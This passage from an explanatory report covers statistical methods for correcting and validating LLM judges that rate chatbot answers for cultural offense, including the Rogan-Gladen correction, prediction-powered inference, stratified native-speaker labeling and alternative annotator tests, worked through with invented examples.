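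Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, had a single model judge the same item in several languages. On a test of causal reasoning, a small model was right 58.6% of the time in the original language. A majority vote across languages reduced this to 49%, about chance. Accuracy rose to 63.4% when they showed the model its verdicts and reasons from the different languages and had it judge again. GPT-4.1 improved from 82.8% to 85.4%. Their tests covered reasoning, reading and factual knowledge, not culture. The method might help a judge that recalls a taboo in only one language, but it adds no information from outside the model.

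Giving every judge in a panel the same answer key would help with the norms it contains, but the judges would also share its mistakes and omissions. Giving each judge a key written by native speakers from a different community might make the judges' errors more independent.

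## Correcting a judge's figures with a native-speaker sample

Even a judge with a good answer key misses some offenses and raises some false alarms, so the share of answers it flags is not the share that offend people. If native speakers label some of the same answers, a developer can measure both kinds of error and estimate the true share.

### The correction formula

A judge flags some answers that offend and some that don't:

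flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

In the earlier invented example of two cultures, the judge flagged 10% of the answers in culture B, with a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 30%. The formula gives 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%, which is the true rate. A developer without native labels from culture B might instead use the sensitivity of 90% from culture A, which the judge represents well. The formula would then give 0.05 / 0.85 = 5.9%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 10%. Culture A's corrected rate is 10%, so the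 developer would also conclude that the chatbot offends more often in A, when it actually offends more often in B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the actual difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

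### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Suppose native speakers label 200 randomly chosen answers from culture B and find 40 of them offensive. The judge flagged 12 of those 40, and 8 of the 160 harmless ones. The judge's sensitivity, 12 out of 40, has a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.45. That uncertainty alone means the true rate of offensive answers could be from about 12% to 38%.

The specificity matters just as much. Its interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.97, so the estimate could fall anywhere from 2% to 27% even if the sensitivity were exactly 30%. False alarms make up 40% of this judge's flags, so a small error in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated number of flags that mark real offenses.

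Lee and colleagues give an interval that combines both uncertainties with the chance variation in the flag rate. For 1,000 judged answers from culture B, it runs from about 2% to 35%. The formula's denominator is only 0.25, so dividing by it quadruples every sampling error in the numerator. The 200 native labels alone also give an estimate of 20%, but with an interval from 15% to 26%, so the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

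Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of native labels alone, assuming the judge can grade unlimited answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of the answers offend, and about 93% when a tenth do. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots. None met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another test, AlpacaEval.

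With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalog. For one catalog, it estimated specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The corrected rate is negative whenever the flag rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate.

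### Choosing the answers to label

Native speakers who review only flagged answers can't measure the judge's sensitivity, because they never see the offenses it missed, such as the 140 in culture B.

Most of the uncertainty is in the passed answers, so they need most of the labels. A developer who can collect 300 labels for 100 flagged answers and 900 passed ones can estimate the total number of offensive answers by multiplying the share of offensive answers in each group by the group's size and adding the results. Labeling 30 flagged and 270 passed answers, in proportion to the group sizes, would give a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. Labeling all 100 flagged answers and only 200 passed ones would increase it to about 4.0 points.

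The labeled answers also have to come from the tested model. In the selection-effect example, the judge caught 74% of the offenses researchers had written but only 33% of those the chatbot committed. If the judge's specificity were 95% and the true rate 14%, using 74% in the formula would give an estimate below 6%.

Annotators should not see the judge's verdicts. The labeling form in the study of recommendations displayed them, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls people's labels toward the judge's. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes a better procedure. The researchers drew 15 answers from each of nine models for every type of score, spread them across the judge's score levels, and gave experts sheets without the model's name or the judge's label. Such a sample overrepresents unusual scores, so its raw agreement rate does not show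 how well the judge ordinarily performs.

Labels used to improve a judge can't also measure its errors. If a developer puts some of the labeled answers into the judge's prompt as examples, the judge will do unusually well on them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing data in this way makes confidence intervals too narrow.

### Sampling when offenses are rare

If only 1% of answers offend, a random sample of 200 will contain about two offensive ones and has a 13% chance of containing none. A judge that gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels can help. The developer divides the answers into bands by score, takes a random sample from every band, and weights each result by the size of its band. The table gives an invented example.

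| Judge's score | Answers | Native labels | Labeled offensive | Estimated offenses in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 100 | 8 | 40 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 150 | 3 | 30 |
| Low | 8,000 | 350 | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | 12 | 93 |

The estimated rate is 0.93%. Without weighting, it would be 2% (12 offenses in 600 labels), because the sample overrepresents high-scoring answers. The estimate is sensitive to the low band, where each offense found represents about 23 answers. If the native speakers had found none there, the estimate would have been 0.70%, and if they had found two, 1.16%.

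In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested such designs on existing human labels for three sets of chatbot comparisons and 19 question-answering systems. They hid the labels and revealed only those that each method selected. They recommend sampling every band in proportion to its size as a starting point. With the answers already divided into ten bands, correcting the estimate with the judge's scores reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests.

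Taking more labels from some bands than from others helped in some datasets. In others it increased the error, because people's labels varied even where the judge's scores were confident. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's confidence to decide where to collect human labels. That is risky for a poorly represented culture, because a judge that fails to detect a taboo may give an insulting answer a very confident score as harmless. The low band therefore needs a substantial sample even if the judge's scores there are all close to zero.

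A developer can use a small trial round to decide how many labels each band should get, but the trial labels use part of the budget and can distort the result. When Liu and colleagues pooled trial labels with later ones for the question-answering systems, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines native labels with a judge's verdicts without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific studies that have many machine predictions and few measurements. For a judge of offense, it takes the flag rate on all the answers and adds the difference between the native speakers' rate and the judge's rate on a random sample:

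estimate = overall flag rate + (native rate in sample − flag rate in sample)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of all answers. In a random sample of 200, it flags 12% and native speakers find 22% offensive. The estimate is 10% + (22% − 12%) = 20%. The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all answers, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many offensive answers, so the method lowers the native speakers' 22% to 20%.

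The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is. If the judge never flags anything, both flag rates are zero and only the native rate remains. But an erratic judge can make the estimate less precise than the native labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that depends on how informative the judge is:

estimate = native rate in sample + λ × (overall flag rate − flag rate in sample)

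Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. For culture B, the best λ is about 0.44 when judged answers are plentiful, which gives an estimate of 22% + 0.44 × (10% − 12%), or about 21%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate has no systematic error for any λ fixed in advance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and finds prediction-powered inference more precise than the correction formula. The table uses the paper's equations to show, for each of the two invented cultures, how many randomly sampled answers native speakers must label to estimate the rate to within five percentage points. It assumes the judge has graded a practically unlimited number of answers.

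| Method | Culture A (sensitivity 90%) | Culture B (sensitivity 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Native labels alone | 140 | 250 |
| Correction formula | 110 | 1,970 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 80 | 260 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 60 | 220 |

The judge can replace more than half of the native labels in culture A but at most about a tenth in culture B, where annotators are likely to be harder to find. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such samples and warns that treating predictions as real labels leads to samples that are too small.

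Lee and colleagues point out that the correction formula, unlike prediction-powered inference, still works when offenses are more common in the labeled sample than among all the answers, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. If a developer assembled a sample from culture B in which half of the answers offend, the judge would flag 17.5% of them, and the original form of prediction-powered inference would give 10% + (50% − 17.5%) = 42.5% instead of the true rate of 20%. Sampling at random, or weighting the bands as in the earlier table, avoids this error.

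### The alternative annotator test

A developer who wants to act on individual verdicts, for example by blocking answers, needs to know whether the judge is about as reliable as another native speaker. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure for testing this. It requires at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 labeled items are usually enough.

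The test leaves out one annotator at a time. On each answer, the judge or the omitted annotator wins by agreeing with more of the remaining annotators, and a tie counts as a win for both. The judge beats that annotator if its share of wins is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained workers and 10 for crowd workers. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after an adjustment for repeated testing.

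On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with at least one prompting method. None of the datasets concerned cultural offense. In one, on emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity but failed on several criteria that require more understanding of emotions or context.

The basic version of the test can pass a useless judge when offenses are uncommon. Suppose three experts agree that 10 of 100 answers are offensive, and the judge never flags anything. It ties with every expert on 90 answers and loses on 10, so it trails by 10 points. The judge passes because the test allows a gap of 20 points.

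Calderon and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest weighting each answer by how rare its label is. The 10 offensive answers then count as much as the 90 harmless ones, so the judge is 50 points behind and fails. For subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language, they also suggest giving more weight to answers that a single annotator flags, or to annotators from minority groups. They advise testing each domain separately, so a pass in Hindi would not justify using the judge in Telugu.

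The original test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much the agreement among the three changes. By default, the judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. Because the agreement measure corrects for chance, the judge that never flags anything would fail this test.

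Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the judge passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best prompt for each, it passed in 95. About 100 items were often enough for the test. They recommend it only when chance-corrected agreement between people is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. Agreement on the labels for reclaimed slurs discussed earlier is mostly below 0.2.

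A pass shows that the judge's labels are consistent with the annotators' labels. The test can't detect errors that the judge and the annotators share. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately on a religious minority if its objections matter, which requires at least three labels per item from members of that group.

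### When to ask people and when to drop the judge

A developer should drop the judge if the interval for sensitivity + specificity − 1 includes zero, because its flags may carry no information. It is also reasonable to stop using the judge for measurement in a case like culture B, where 250 native labels alone would give as good an estimate as 220 labels plus a judge. The judge could still help find training examples. In culture B, 60% of the flagged answers offend, compared with 20% of all answers, so native speakers would find offenses three times as fast among the flagged ones.

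Even if the judge passes the tests and stays in use, people should still review some answers. These should include answers where an error would do serious harm, such as those that touch on blasphemy laws, and answers on which several judges disagree. People should also review a random share of the confidently passed answers, since judges that make the same mistake won't disagree. Answers chosen for their difficulty don't belong in the random sample used to estimate the rate.

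The number of labels needed grows quickly because the judge's error rates can differ by culture and by tested model. Comparing four chatbots in five cultures, with 250 answers per chatbot in each culture and three annotators per answer, takes 15,000 labels. *TukaBench* obtained 750 labels per language, and the check on XL-SafetyBench's judge used only 50 per country.

Suitable labels are also scarcest where judges perform worst, according to the survey by Doğruöz and colleagues. At least half of the languages were low-resource in only 8 of the 33 studies it covers, and 6 of those 8 focused on South Asia. The only sub-Saharan African languages in the studies were Maasai, Swahili and Yorùbá. Doğruöz and colleagues recommend having people check at least a small part of the data and documenting who they are and which population they represent.

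Fiedler proposes a checklist for reporting judge-based results. A report should state whether and how the figures were corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels covered every tested model or only one. It should also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and explain which sources of chance the intervals cover. When the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method that gives the most favorable number.

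*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows much of this advice. It used a judge to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. It reports the judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94), and its intervals include the uncertainty in both. It also acknowledges assuming, without testing, that the judge's error rates are the same for comments written by people as for those involving AI.

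For culture B, a developer could write: "The judge flagged 10% of 1,000 answers. Native speakers labeled a random 200 of them and found 40 offensive (20%, 95% interval 15% to 26%). The judge had flagged 12 of those 40, so we do not use its 10% figure."
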